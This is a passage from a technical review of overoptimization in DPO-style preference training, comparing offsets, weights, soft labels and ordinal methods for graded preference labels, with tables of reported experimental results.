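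Rafailov and colleagues looked for overoptimization in the same Pythia summarization experiments they used to study falling likelihoods. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass over 92,000 pairs, using the DPO, IPO and SLiC losses with seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of 256 unseen posts with the summaries in the dataset.

With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. Runs with a loose constraint did best after about 25% of the data and then got worse. Repeated data can't be the cause, because the model had seen each pair at most once by then. With 256 posts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 3 percentage points, so the evidence comes from the shape of the curves rather than any single comparison. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves with a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, on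 dialogue data.

The formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these results, with GPT-4 win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and fall in win rate but don't establish that the curve has a logarithmic term.

Model size mattered more than Gao and colleagues had found. The 1B model moved furthest from its reference and declined almost at once, while the 6.9B model was less prone to decline. The two findings are compatible because Gao and colleagues had also found that larger reward models help. In DPO the language model is also the reward model, so making it larger improves both.

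### Did IPO's bounded target help?

Responses worsened less with IPO than with the other two losses. Models trained with IPO ended closer to the reference model at the same beta, and the 6.9B model showed little or no decline.

IPO's shorter distance from the reference model is partly due to how beta is scaled, since DPO needs a higher beta to stay equally close. The 6.9B model's flatter win-rate curve is better evidence that the bounded target helped.

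SLiC's hinge loss also stops rewarding a wider margin once the margin reaches 1, yet SLiC declined much as DPO did. Unlike the hinge loss, IPO pulls a margin back if it overshoots the target, which can happen because training on other pairs changes the same parameters. This pull may be what protects IPO, rather than the point at which the reward for widening stops.

### The usual training statistics don't show the decline

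Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted win rate among models of the same size. IPO showed a weak link between accuracy and win rate across all runs, but only because larger models did better on both. A developer therefore can't tell from a rising margin and rising accuracy whether the model is still improving.

Length was one feature the models exploited. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a response best predicted its implicit reward in the smallest model and in runs that stayed near the reference model. They suggest that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or is kept close to the reference model. Adding a length penalty changed the curve but didn't remove the decline, so length can't be the whole explanation.

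### Why pair data leave room for bad responses

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little preference pairs determine about implicit rewards. Each pair constrains only the difference between the rewards of its two responses. A dataset of 1,000 pairs on separate prompts therefore constrains only 1,000 differences among 2,000 rewards, and it does not constrain the rewards of any other responses.

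Their smallest example has one prompt and three responses. One annotator prefers the first response to the second, another prefers the second, and nobody judges the third. If the reference model is equally likely to write the first two, DPO's loss is lowest whenever the trained model is also equally likely to write them. The loss is therefore the same whether the trained model writes each of them half the time or almost never writes either and nearly always writes the third, even if the third is gibberish.

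The example uses conflicting labels so that the loss has a finite minimum. But even without them, lowering the probabilities of both responses by the same factor would leave the margin unchanged.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this freedom affects training in a toy version of text generation. A small network made three choices in a row, with three options each time, so there were 27 possible sequences. They trained it to imitate three of these, then trained it on one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, and the sequences in the pair often became less likely. Repeated DPO runs ended with different distributions, as expected if many solutions fit equally well.

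The toy task exaggerates the shortage of data and doesn't prove that the same mechanism causes the decline in language models. But IPO's bounded target gave no protection in the toy task, just as it didn't prevent displacement in the one-word experiments by Razin and colleagues.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe the problem in terms of coverage. Suppose the three possible responses to a prompt make up 4%, 93% and 3% of the dataset, and the second is the best. For a model that always gives one response, their measure of poor coverage is one divided by that response's share of the data, or 1.08 for the best response and 33 for the rarest. Existing guarantees for DPO depend on the worst case, 33, because DPO treats rewards as equally reliable whether they are estimated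 from a handful of comparisons or from thousands. It can therefore favor a rare response that looks good by luck.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* that the penalty for leaving the reference model, which should limit the damage, weakens as the model moves. The squared term in the quadratic approximation of the DPO loss acts like the KL penalty if the responses come from the model being trained. With a fixed dataset, it restrains the model only on the kind of response the reference model would write. In a four-response problem, they compared the directions in which this term and the real KL penalty push the model. The directions nearly matched when beta was high, but diverged when beta was low and were sometimes opposed.

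### Larger and newer models

Overoptimization also occurs in models other than the small Pythia ones. Barla and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 34 billion on UltraFeedback. With DPO, all four models' win rates against the starting model rose over the first few passes through the data and then dropped. The decline came later than in the Pythia runs, perhaps because they trained only small add-on modules and froze the rest of each model. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3.2-3B and a gold reward model, DPO and most of the variants they tested peaked after 30–40% of the data when beta was 0.01. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats overoptimization as intrinsic to learning from preferences rather than specific to RLHF.

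The most direct evidence about the gap comes from Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss with six settings each. Throughout training, they recorded the average log-probability per token that the models assigned to unseen chosen and rejected responses. They then used a leading reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

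The best models usually had middling log-probabilities for both the chosen and rejected responses, not the widest gap between them. On UltraFeedback, DPO and IPO runs with excessively large gaps got worse after about 1,000 steps, or roughly half a pass through the data. This gap leaves out the reference model, so it isn't exactly the margin, but for a fixed set of pairs a wider average gap generally means a wider margin.

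Shi and colleagues link the rise and fall to diversity. As chosen responses become less likely, other wordings become more likely, which at first helps on new prompts. Later the model starts to give more probability to words that people wouldn't choose. Factual recall suffers even at the helpful stage, as models that kept the chosen responses more likely did better on two question-answering tests. The best stopping point may therefore differ between open-ended writing and factual questions.

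### Training on the model's own responses

If the problem is that probability moves to responses nobody has judged, judging those responses should help. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared training on a fixed dataset with training on fresh pairs of responses from the current model. They labelled the fresh pairs with a preference model trained on the fixed dataset. Both kinds of training used the IPO loss, so the loss couldn't explain any difference in results.

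Fresh responses gave a higher peak win rate on all four tasks (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat). *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly found that adding fresh data gave DPO more reward for the same KL divergence. But win rates still rose and then fell in Tang and colleagues' experiments. The labelling model became less accurate as the responses moved away from its training data, which is the original problem with separate reward models.

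Tang and colleagues saved all the fresh pairs from one run, shuffled them and trained another model on them. On most tasks, this was little better than using the original dataset, so the benefit didn't come simply from seeing a wider range of responses. The model apparently needs to train on its own responses when it is likely to write them.

Models trained on fresh data wrote better responses than those trained on fixed data, even though they ranked less than 50% of the original pairs correctly, compared with 60–70% for the fixed-data models. A developer who judged the models by their margins on the dataset would have picked the ones that wrote worse responses.

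Tang and colleagues built a dataset that paired responses from early in training with responses from much later, so that the two differed widely in quality. The wider contrast didn't improve the results by itself, but having at least one response in each pair from the starting model did. The model may learn little from a clear preference between two responses it would rarely write.

### Stopping early and raising beta

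The simplest remedies are to stop training sooner or to raise beta, which have much the same effect. Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the model stopped closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance didn't improve. A higher beta in DPO could also stop the model too early, before its gold score peaks.

The loss on unseen pairs is a poor basis for deciding when to stop training early. In the runs of Barla and colleagues, the checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest win rate. Checking response quality after every pass of training is practical, because generating and judging responses from their 8B model took about half an hour on one GPU, compared with 3.6 hours for a single pass. They are therefore too pessimistic when they rule out early stopping on the grounds that nobody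 can monitor response quality during training. However, the judge is another language model, and using its judgements to select a checkpoint can favour its biases.

Shi and colleagues propose a signal that is easier to compute, the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens, which is high when the model spreads its probability evenly among them. Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in quality. The signal didn't work for the hinge loss, where entropy kept rising. The warning sign in that case was a fall in the total probability of the ten tokens.

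Nguyen and colleagues build the stopping into the loss. They weight each pair by how likely the current model is to write both responses, relative to the reference model, and cap the weight to keep training stable. In the earlier example, where the log-probabilities fell from −40 to −45 and from −42 to −60, the weight would be $e^{-23}$, or about one ten-billionth, so the pair would have almost no further influence, however small its margin.

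With a beta of 0.01, this prevented the decline in their summarization test. At a more ordinary beta of 0.05 and a single pass over the data, the gains were smaller:

| Method | Dialogue win rate | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO (a stronger penalty for leaving the reference) | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
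| DPO with weighted pairs | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

Three of the four remedies did worse than plain DPO on dialogue. Methods that guard against overoptimization can make responses worse when training would have stopped before quality declined anyway.

### A fixed cap or one that varies with strength?

These experiments support limiting how far the margin grows. IPO's fixed target kept the largest Pythia model from declining, and the widest gaps didn't produce the best Command R models. But a limit isn't enough by itself, since Tang et al. and Shi et al. both saw IPO models get worse.

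None of these experiments tested a cap that varies with the strength of preference. Within a run, every pair had the same target, whether the preference was trivial or overwhelming. Nguyen and colleagues had a gold model that could score every response, so they could have measured how much better each chosen response was, but they recorded only which response won.

PEPO, the method Barla and colleagues propose, comes closest. It trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours responses that all of them consider likely. Its loss also adds a small number to each margin, so that a smaller margin is enough. In their theory, this number depends on how many comparisons support the label. In practice, they used 0.1 for every pair, and other values made no substantial difference. Even the theoretical version tracks how much evidence there is for a preference, not how strong the preference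 is.

The results also don't show which pairs cause the decline, because they are averages over whole datasets. If the decline comes mainly from widening the margin on pairs where the responses are nearly equal, a lower cap for weak preferences should help. If it comes from widening the margin too far on any pair, raising the cap for strong preferences could make the decline start sooner.

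## How is a graded label turned into an offset or a weight?

A simple way to use a graded label is to give each grade its own offset, so that a stronger preference requires a larger lead. Meta did this when it trained a reward model for its Llama 2 chat models. The loss in *Llama 2* (2023) is

$$-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - \Delta)$$

where the offset $\Delta$ depends only on the grade. Meta compared two sets of offsets with no offset at all. The table lists the offsets and the share of unseen pairs that each reward model ranked correctly:

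| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small offsets | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
| Large offsets | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Accuracy with no offset | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy with small offsets | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Accuracy with large offsets | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

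The large offsets raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on the strongest pairs and lowered it slightly on the weakest. The small offsets gave most of that gain without lowering accuracy on any grade. Overall accuracy rose by half a point at most, partly because strong preferences were a minority. (The overall figure of 62.5% is well below 65.1%, the unweighted average of the four grades.) Meta considered the strong pairs the most important for improving the chat model.

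Accuracy rose steeply with the grade even without an offset. *Llama 2* also reports that annotators agreed more often on stronger preferences. This suggests, independently of HelpSteer3's filter, that grades carry some information about agreement.

As a side effect, the offsets pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, and the larger offsets did so more. A reward model can meet an offset by scaling up all its scores, which leaves every ranking unchanged. But reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves, so scaling them up can change what the chat model learns.

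### DPO with an offset

Amini and colleagues applied this loss to DPO and gave it a probabilistic meaning. Their method, ODPO, starts from the Gumbel noise described earlier. Let $R_c$ and $R_r$ be the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, each with its own random error added. The difference between them follows a logistic distribution centred on the margin $m$, so

$$P(R_c - R_r > 0) = \sigma(m), \qquad P(R_c - R_r > \Delta) = \sigma(m - \Delta)$$

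Plain DPO maximizes $\sigma(m)$, the probability that the annotator prefers the chosen response at all, while ODPO maximizes $\sigma(m-\Delta)$, the probability that the annotator prefers it by more than $\Delta$. If the margin $m$ is 1, the probability that the annotator prefers the chosen response is 73%. The probability is 50% that they prefer it by more than 1, and 12% that they prefer it by more than 3.

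Under this interpretation, ODPO uses a grade only as a lower limit on the perceived difference. The grade also implies an upper limit, because an annotator who answers "slightly better" could have answered "much better" and did not.

The offset comes from scores for the two responses:

$$\Delta = \alpha\, f\big(\text{score}(y_c) - \text{score}(y_r)\big)$$

Here $f$ is any increasing function and $\alpha$ scales the offset, so $\alpha = 0$ gives plain DPO. The scores can come from people or from an automatic measure. In their main experiments, Amini and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and used the logarithm for $f$, so the offset is zero when the scores differ by 1 and negative when they differ by less.

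### What the ODPO experiments measured

In a sentiment test, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier chose the better response in each pair and supplied the scores. The table compares the two methods at a beta of 0.5, with reward as judged by the classifier:

| Training pairs | Reward, DPO | Reward, ODPO | KL from reference, DPO | KL from reference, ODPO |
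|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 7,500 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4.13 | 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 32.32 | 18.73 |

ODPO got higher reward at every dataset size, and on average it stayed closer to the reference model. The researchers also tried 14 values of beta and identified the Pareto front, the set of results that no other result beat on both reward and KL divergence. ODPO produced the whole front with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of it with 7,500.

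A second experiment trained GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, to be less toxic, using scores from a toxicity classifier. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced toxicity, while ODPO cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched ODPO, and ODPO's share of the Pareto front fell from 100% to 57%. ODPO's advantage may therefore be largest when data are scarce.

Only the summarization experiment used human scores. People had rated summaries of Reddit posts on a seven-point scale, and Amini and colleagues used the ratings to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 then compared the two methods' summaries of 100 unseen posts at five temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random):

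| Temperature | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODPO's win rate over DPO | 51% | 50% | 62% | 48% | 57% |

With 100 posts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the result at a temperature of 0.5 stands out from an even split. ODPO also beat human-written summaries more often than DPO did on average, and the difference was significant at temperatures of 0 and 0.5. These results are modest evidence for using human scores, but their support for graded labels is indirect, because people rated each summary separately and didn't report how strongly they preferred one to the other.

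The logarithm also complicates the sentiment result. The classifier's reward lies between 0 and 0.5 for a negative review and between 1.5 and 2 for a positive one. If one review is positive and the other negative, the gap is at least 1 and the offset lies between 0 and 0.69. If both have the same sentiment, the gap is at most 0.5 and the offset is −0.69 or lower. For two positive reviews that differ by 0.01, the offset is −4.6, which reduces the pair's initial weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.01. ODPO may have done well in this test mainly because it gave almost no weight to pairs with trivial differences, rather than because it required wider margins for pairs with large ones.

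### What an offset does during training

An offset $\Delta$ changes the gradient weight of a pair with margin $m$ from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(\Delta - m)$. We call this factor the pair's pull, to distinguish it from a weight that a developer multiplies the loss by. At a margin of 1, the pull is 0.27 with no offset, 0.50 with an offset of 1 and 0.88 with an offset of 3.

A pair with one label still has no finite target margin, so an offset of 3 doesn't stop the margin at 3. The offset only keeps the gradient large for longer as the margin grows.

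A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that pairs don't influence one another and that each step widens a pair's margin in proportion to its pull. The table shows the margins after the same number of steps, and then after ten times as many:

| Offset | Pull at a margin of 1 | Margin after some training | Margin after ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
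| 3 | 0.88 | 5.7 | 8.3 |

All three margins keep growing, but the gaps between them approach the gaps between the offsets. In this setting, offsets make margins follow the grades, while the amount of training determines how large the margins are overall. Real pairs share parameters, so the gaps would match less closely.

### A grade has no natural size in implicit reward

A label such as "much better" only ranks the strength of a preference, while an offset is an amount of implicit reward. Assigning the label the number 3 doesn't establish that the offset should be 3 rather than 0.3 or 30.

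The Bradley-Terry model gives implicit reward a unit by tying each margin to a probability of preferring the chosen response. A developer could measure how often annotators agree on pairs of each grade and convert those frequencies into offsets. But those offsets would measure agreement, and the grades were meant to capture more than that.

Beta makes the choice harder because it determines how far the odds must shift to reach a given margin. If a developer lowers beta without changing the offsets, the model has to change much more at every grade.

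The scale of the offset mattered in the sentiment test. When Amini and colleagues used the raw score gap, the model reached a reward of 0.8 at a KL divergence of about 1, compared with a divergence of 0.4 when they used the gap's logarithm. Both versions still beat plain DPO. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 towards 1 tended to increase the reward but also moved the model further from its reference. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the right scaling can depend on the task.

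### Multiplying the loss by the grade

Wang and colleagues proposed an alternative for HelpSteer2 called Scaled Bradley-Terry, which multiplies the loss by the grade:

$$-w \log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The weight $w$ is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Training on a pair with a weight of 3 is like including it in the dataset three times. The loss doesn't require the chosen response to lead by any particular amount.

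An offset and a weight act at different moments. The table gives the pull of a "much better" pair under each method, depending on how far the chosen response currently leads:

| Current lead | Neither | Offset of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

If the model ranks the pair badly wrong, the offset adds almost nothing to the loss gradient with respect to the margin, because that gradient is already close to its unweighted maximum of 1. The weight triples it. Once the chosen response is well ahead, the gradient stays large with the offset but becomes small with the weight.

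For large leads, a weight of $w$ has the same effect as an offset of $\log w$, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 eventually spread the leads about as much as offsets of 0, 0.7 and 1.1. For the same reason, late in training, ODPO with a logarithmic offset behaves like DPO with each pair weighted by its score gap.

Weights and offsets can favour different responses when labels conflict. Suppose 60% of annotators call A slightly better and 40% call B much better. With weights of 1 and 3, the minority's votes count for twice as much in total as the majority's, so the DPO target margin is −0.69, in favour of B. With offsets of 1 and 3, the target is about 0.4 in favour of A, almost the same as with no grades at all. HelpSteer2 has only one combined label per pair, but the same thing could happen across similar pairs that a model can't distinguish.

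Weights avoid part of the units problem because only the ratios between them matter, and beta doesn't affect those ratios. Multiplying every weight by ten is equivalent to taking larger steps, and Adam-type optimizers, which most developers use, largely cancel that effect. The ratios are still a free choice. INF-ORM, a reward model trained on GPT-4o's grades, used weights of 10, 3 and 1 instead of 3, 2 and 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adopts the same numbers and calls the result a loss "with margin", although the number multiplies the loss and isn't subtracted from anything.

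For its next generation of models, Meta dropped the offset because its benefit shrank as the dataset grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The company still collected grades on a four-point scale, but used them to select data. It trained the reward model and ran DPO only on pairs with one of the top two grades, which in effect gave those pairs a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

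### Which works better in reward models?

Wang and colleagues compared the losses on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base. They also repeated the comparison from a better starting point, a version of that model that had already learned to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings. The scores are from RewardBench:

| Loss | Starting from the base model | Starting from the ratings model |
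|---|---|---|
| No strength information | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Offsets of 1, 2 and 3 | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Weights of 1, 2 and 3 | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The weight came first both times. The ratings model scored 93.0% before any of this training, so only the weighted loss improved on it.

The plain loss and the loss with an offset tied at 91.5% overall, but their accuracy differed by category. The offset raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6%, but lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8% and on hard chat questions from 80.3% to 78.5%.

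Wang and colleagues suggest that the high loss from an offset might drive the model away from a ranking it already has right. If annotators call a response much better and the model gives it a lead of 1, the offset loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the weighted loss. The pair's own gradient still widens the lead, so any harm would have to come from the effect on other pairs. With offsets, a strong-preference pair that the model ranks correctly by 1 has nearly as large a gradient as one it ranks wrongly by 3 (0.88 against 1.00). With weights, the misranked pair's gradient is more than three times as large. Weights also reduce the influence of slight preferences, which Wang and colleagues expect to contain more labelling errors.

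These differences are small and are weak evidence on their own. RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so a score near 92% has a standard error of roughly half a point. The team also picked the best checkpoint of each run by its RewardBench score, which adds noise to the comparison, and tested only one set of offsets. Llama 2's smaller offsets did slightly better overall than its larger ones, so a different scale might have changed the order.

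Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, found no consistent winner. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle differences and style. They also tried a method of their own that learns the boundaries between grades:

| Training data and base model | RM-Bench: offset | RM-Bench: weight | RM-Bench: learned | RewardBench: offset | RewardBench: weight | RewardBench: learned |
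|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.7% | 62.1% | 65.1% | 80.2% | 75.7% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 60.7% | 63.0% | 64.7% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 62.5% | 60.5% | 63.7% | 76.8% | 78.1% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 65.0% | 67.3% | 67.6% | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 62.0% | 58.4% | 60.1% | 72.7% | 75.6% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 60.9% | 60.7% | 61.5% | 70.7% | 73.0% | 76.4% |

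The weight scored higher than the offset in five of six cases on RewardBench, but the offset scored higher in four of six on RM-Bench. Which one does better changes from one base model to the next, which suggests that much of the variation is noise. These models trained for eight passes over the data. Wang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models overfitted after one pass, so overtraining may have caused some of the low scores.

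### Learning the boundaries instead of choosing them

Afsharrad and colleagues object to offsets and weights alike on the grounds that developers pick the numbers by hand, without a model of how people assign grades. Their own method uses ordinal regression, an established statistical technique for ordered categories. As in the earlier example with cutpoints, an annotator reports whichever grade covers the perceived difference, noise included. If "better" covers differences from $a$ to $b$ and the reward model gives the chosen response a lead of $s$, the probability of the grade is

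$$P(\text{better}) = \sigma(b - s) - \sigma(a - s)$$

Training adjusts the boundaries $a$ and $b$ together with the reward model. This loss uses the upper limit that ODPO leaves out, so for given boundaries, the loss on a single "better" label is lowest at a finite lead. If the grade covers leads from 1 to 2, that lead is 1.5. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows only for the top grade, which has no upper boundary.

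Learning the boundaries doesn't completely remove the units problem. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model already puts every training pair in the right grade, multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by the same number above 1 lowers the loss further. They add a penalty on large boundaries to keep the rewards and boundaries from growing without limit. The developer chooses the strength of that penalty, which influences the scale of the rewards.

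The learned version scored higher than both the offset and the weight in 7 of the 12 comparisons above. On 448 unseen HelpSteer2 pairs, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted boundaries to the offset and weight reward models after training, and those models predicted the exact grade only 16.1% and 10.9% of the time, respectively.

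That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The fitted boundaries missed by 2.2 grades on average for the offset model and 2.7 for the weighted one. Always guessing zero would probably have done better than either, since HelpSteer2's labels have a mean near zero and a standard deviation of about 1.7. The fitting itself may have failed, in which case we can't use these figures to judge how much the two models had learned about preference strength.

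Differences in reward scale can also distort comparisons between models. Afsharrad and colleagues report that when their model ranked a pair wrongly, it scored the rejected response 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8 for a model trained with the plain loss. They interpret the smaller gap as fewer confident mistakes, but the penalty on boundaries also encourages a smaller reward scale, which would shrink the gap too. A fair comparison would divide each figure by the spread of that model's rewards.

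### Do the results carry over to implicit rewards?

Most of this evidence comes from reward models, where doubling the weights of the final scoring layer doubles every margin without changing any generated text. An implicit reward has no such layer, so its margin can widen only if the probabilities of responses change. That change moves the model away from its reference and can lower the probability of the chosen response. An offset that is harmless in a reward model could therefore cause problems in DPO. Higher accuracy at ranking pairs also doesn't guarantee better responses.

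Wang and colleagues did run DPO versions of all three losses on the HelpSteer2 pairs. They scored the results on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares each response with one from GPT-4:

| Model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
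| DPO with offsets | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| DPO with weights | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |

Wang and colleagues call the weighted version the best, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The three DPO models score within 0.7 points of one another on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena Hard they are within 0.3 points, and the 95% intervals extend almost 3 points either way.

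The offsets also had little chance to work as intended. For the offset and weighted versions, the researchers' search settled on a beta of 0.001, a hundredth of the usual default. At that beta, a margin of 1 requires shifting the log-odds between the two responses by 1,000, so the margins probably stayed close to zero throughout training. Near zero, offsets of 1, 2 and 3 give pulls of 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, so the strongest pairs pulled only about 1.3 times as hard as the weakest. With weights, the strongest pairs pulled three times as hard as the weakest at any beta, yet the model still scored about the same as plain DPO.

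## Can strength or confidence be expressed as a probability instead?

Instead of an offset or a weight, a developer can give each grade a target probability, called a soft label. "Much better" might become a 95% chance that the chosen response is the better one, and "slightly better" a 75% chance. If $q$ is that probability and $m$ is the margin, the loss on a pair is

$$L(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

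This is the loss for a split vote with $q$ in place of the share of voters, so the target margin is $\log(q/(1-q))$. Unlike an offset, a soft label gives each pair a finite target, and training lowers the margin if it exceeds that target.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes using soft labels for Apple's reward models. Annotators chose among four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". Afsharrad and colleagues illustrate the approach with the probabilities below. For a DPO model with a beta of 0.1, the last column shows how much reaching each target would multiply the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one.

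| Grade | Soft label | Target margin | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 95% | 2.94 | about 6 trillion |
| Better | 85% | 1.73 | about 34 million |
| Slightly better | 75% | 1.10 | about 59,000 |
| Negligibly better | 65% | 0.62 | about 490 |

The targets follow the grades, but at this beta even a negligible preference changes the odds by a factor of several hundred.

The developer still has to choose the numbers, and the top grade is the most sensitive to that choice. Treating "significantly better" as 99% instead of 95% raises its target from 2.94 to 4.60. But a developer can check a probability more easily than an offset. If 95% is right for the top grade, a new annotator should agree with about 95 of every 100 "significantly better" labels.

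Early in training, a soft label acts much like a weight. At a margin of zero, the gradient with respect to a pair's margin has size $q - \tfrac12$, which is 0.45 for the top grade and 0.15 for the bottom one, the same three-to-one ratio as weights of 3 and 1. The two methods diverge later, when a soft-label pair's margin nears its target and its gradient approaches zero.

Gunter and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than Llama 2's offsets. Afsharrad and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The offset scored higher than the soft label in eight of their 12 reward model comparisons, by as much as 8 percentage points. Different data and probabilities could explain the disagreement. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) is closer to Afsharrad and colleagues' result. It found that soft labels didn't help a reward model tell similar responses apart, while an offset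 helped slightly.

### Margins in proportion to a quality gap

If each response has a numerical score, the soft label can come from the difference between the scores. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, set

$$q = \sigma(\gamma \times \text{score gap})$$

and train with the soft-label loss. The log-odds of $\sigma(z)$ are just $z$, so the target margin is $\gamma$ times the score gap. This is the most literal way to make margins track strength: a gap twice as large has a target twice as large. With a $\gamma$ of 0.5, a gap of 1 point has a target of 0.5 and a gap of 4 points has a target of 2.

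The constant $\gamma$ converts score points into implicit reward. As $\gamma$ grows, every soft label approaches 1 and the method approaches plain DPO. When $\gamma$ is zero, every target margin is zero, which the reference model already satisfies. As with offsets, the method requires choosing a scale, here the single constant $\gamma$, which Kim and colleagues tuned on validation accuracy.

They tested the method, MMPO, on two kinds of data. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 had rated each response from 1 to 10. The other dataset, SHP, consists of replies to Reddit posts, which they scored by upvotes minus downvotes. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10:

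| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

MMPO scored higher than DPO in every row, but the gains are large only on Reddit votes. Training on that data with DPO made the 7B model worse, while MMPO improved it. Llama 3 8B, trained only on UltraFeedback, scored 7.58 with MMPO and 7.41 with DPO.

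Another of their experiments suggests that these scores are noisy. When they dropped the 6% of UltraFeedback pairs with equally rated responses, DPO's score fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Removing so few ties seems unlikely to do that much harm. If the drop is mostly chance, a gain of 0.13 could be chance too.

The results on ranking and overfitting are more informative. MMPO raised the implicit reward's accuracy on RewardBench from 73.0% to 75.6% for Gemma 7B and from 59.4% to 62.3% for Gemma 2B. The 7B model was also much better calibrated on pairs from older human-preference datasets. In a third pass over UltraFeedback, DPO's margins on unseen pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's margins stayed moderate and its score rose.

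Kim and colleagues also trained separate reward models and used them to pick the best of many responses. With the ordinary loss, quality peaked at 64 responses and, for the smaller model, was slightly lower at 256. Quality kept improving with MMPO. Overoptimization usually makes quality peak and then fall, so finite targets seem to help.

Those benefits could come from having any finite target, even one that doesn't follow the score gap. Kim and colleagues partly tested this by giving every pair the same soft label, 0.9 in one run and 0.8 in another. Both runs scored 7.12, below DPO and MMPO. This suggests that the benefit comes from varying the label between pairs, though the comparison is subject to the same noise. A stricter control would shuffle MMPO's soft labels among the pairs.

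### Geometric averaging

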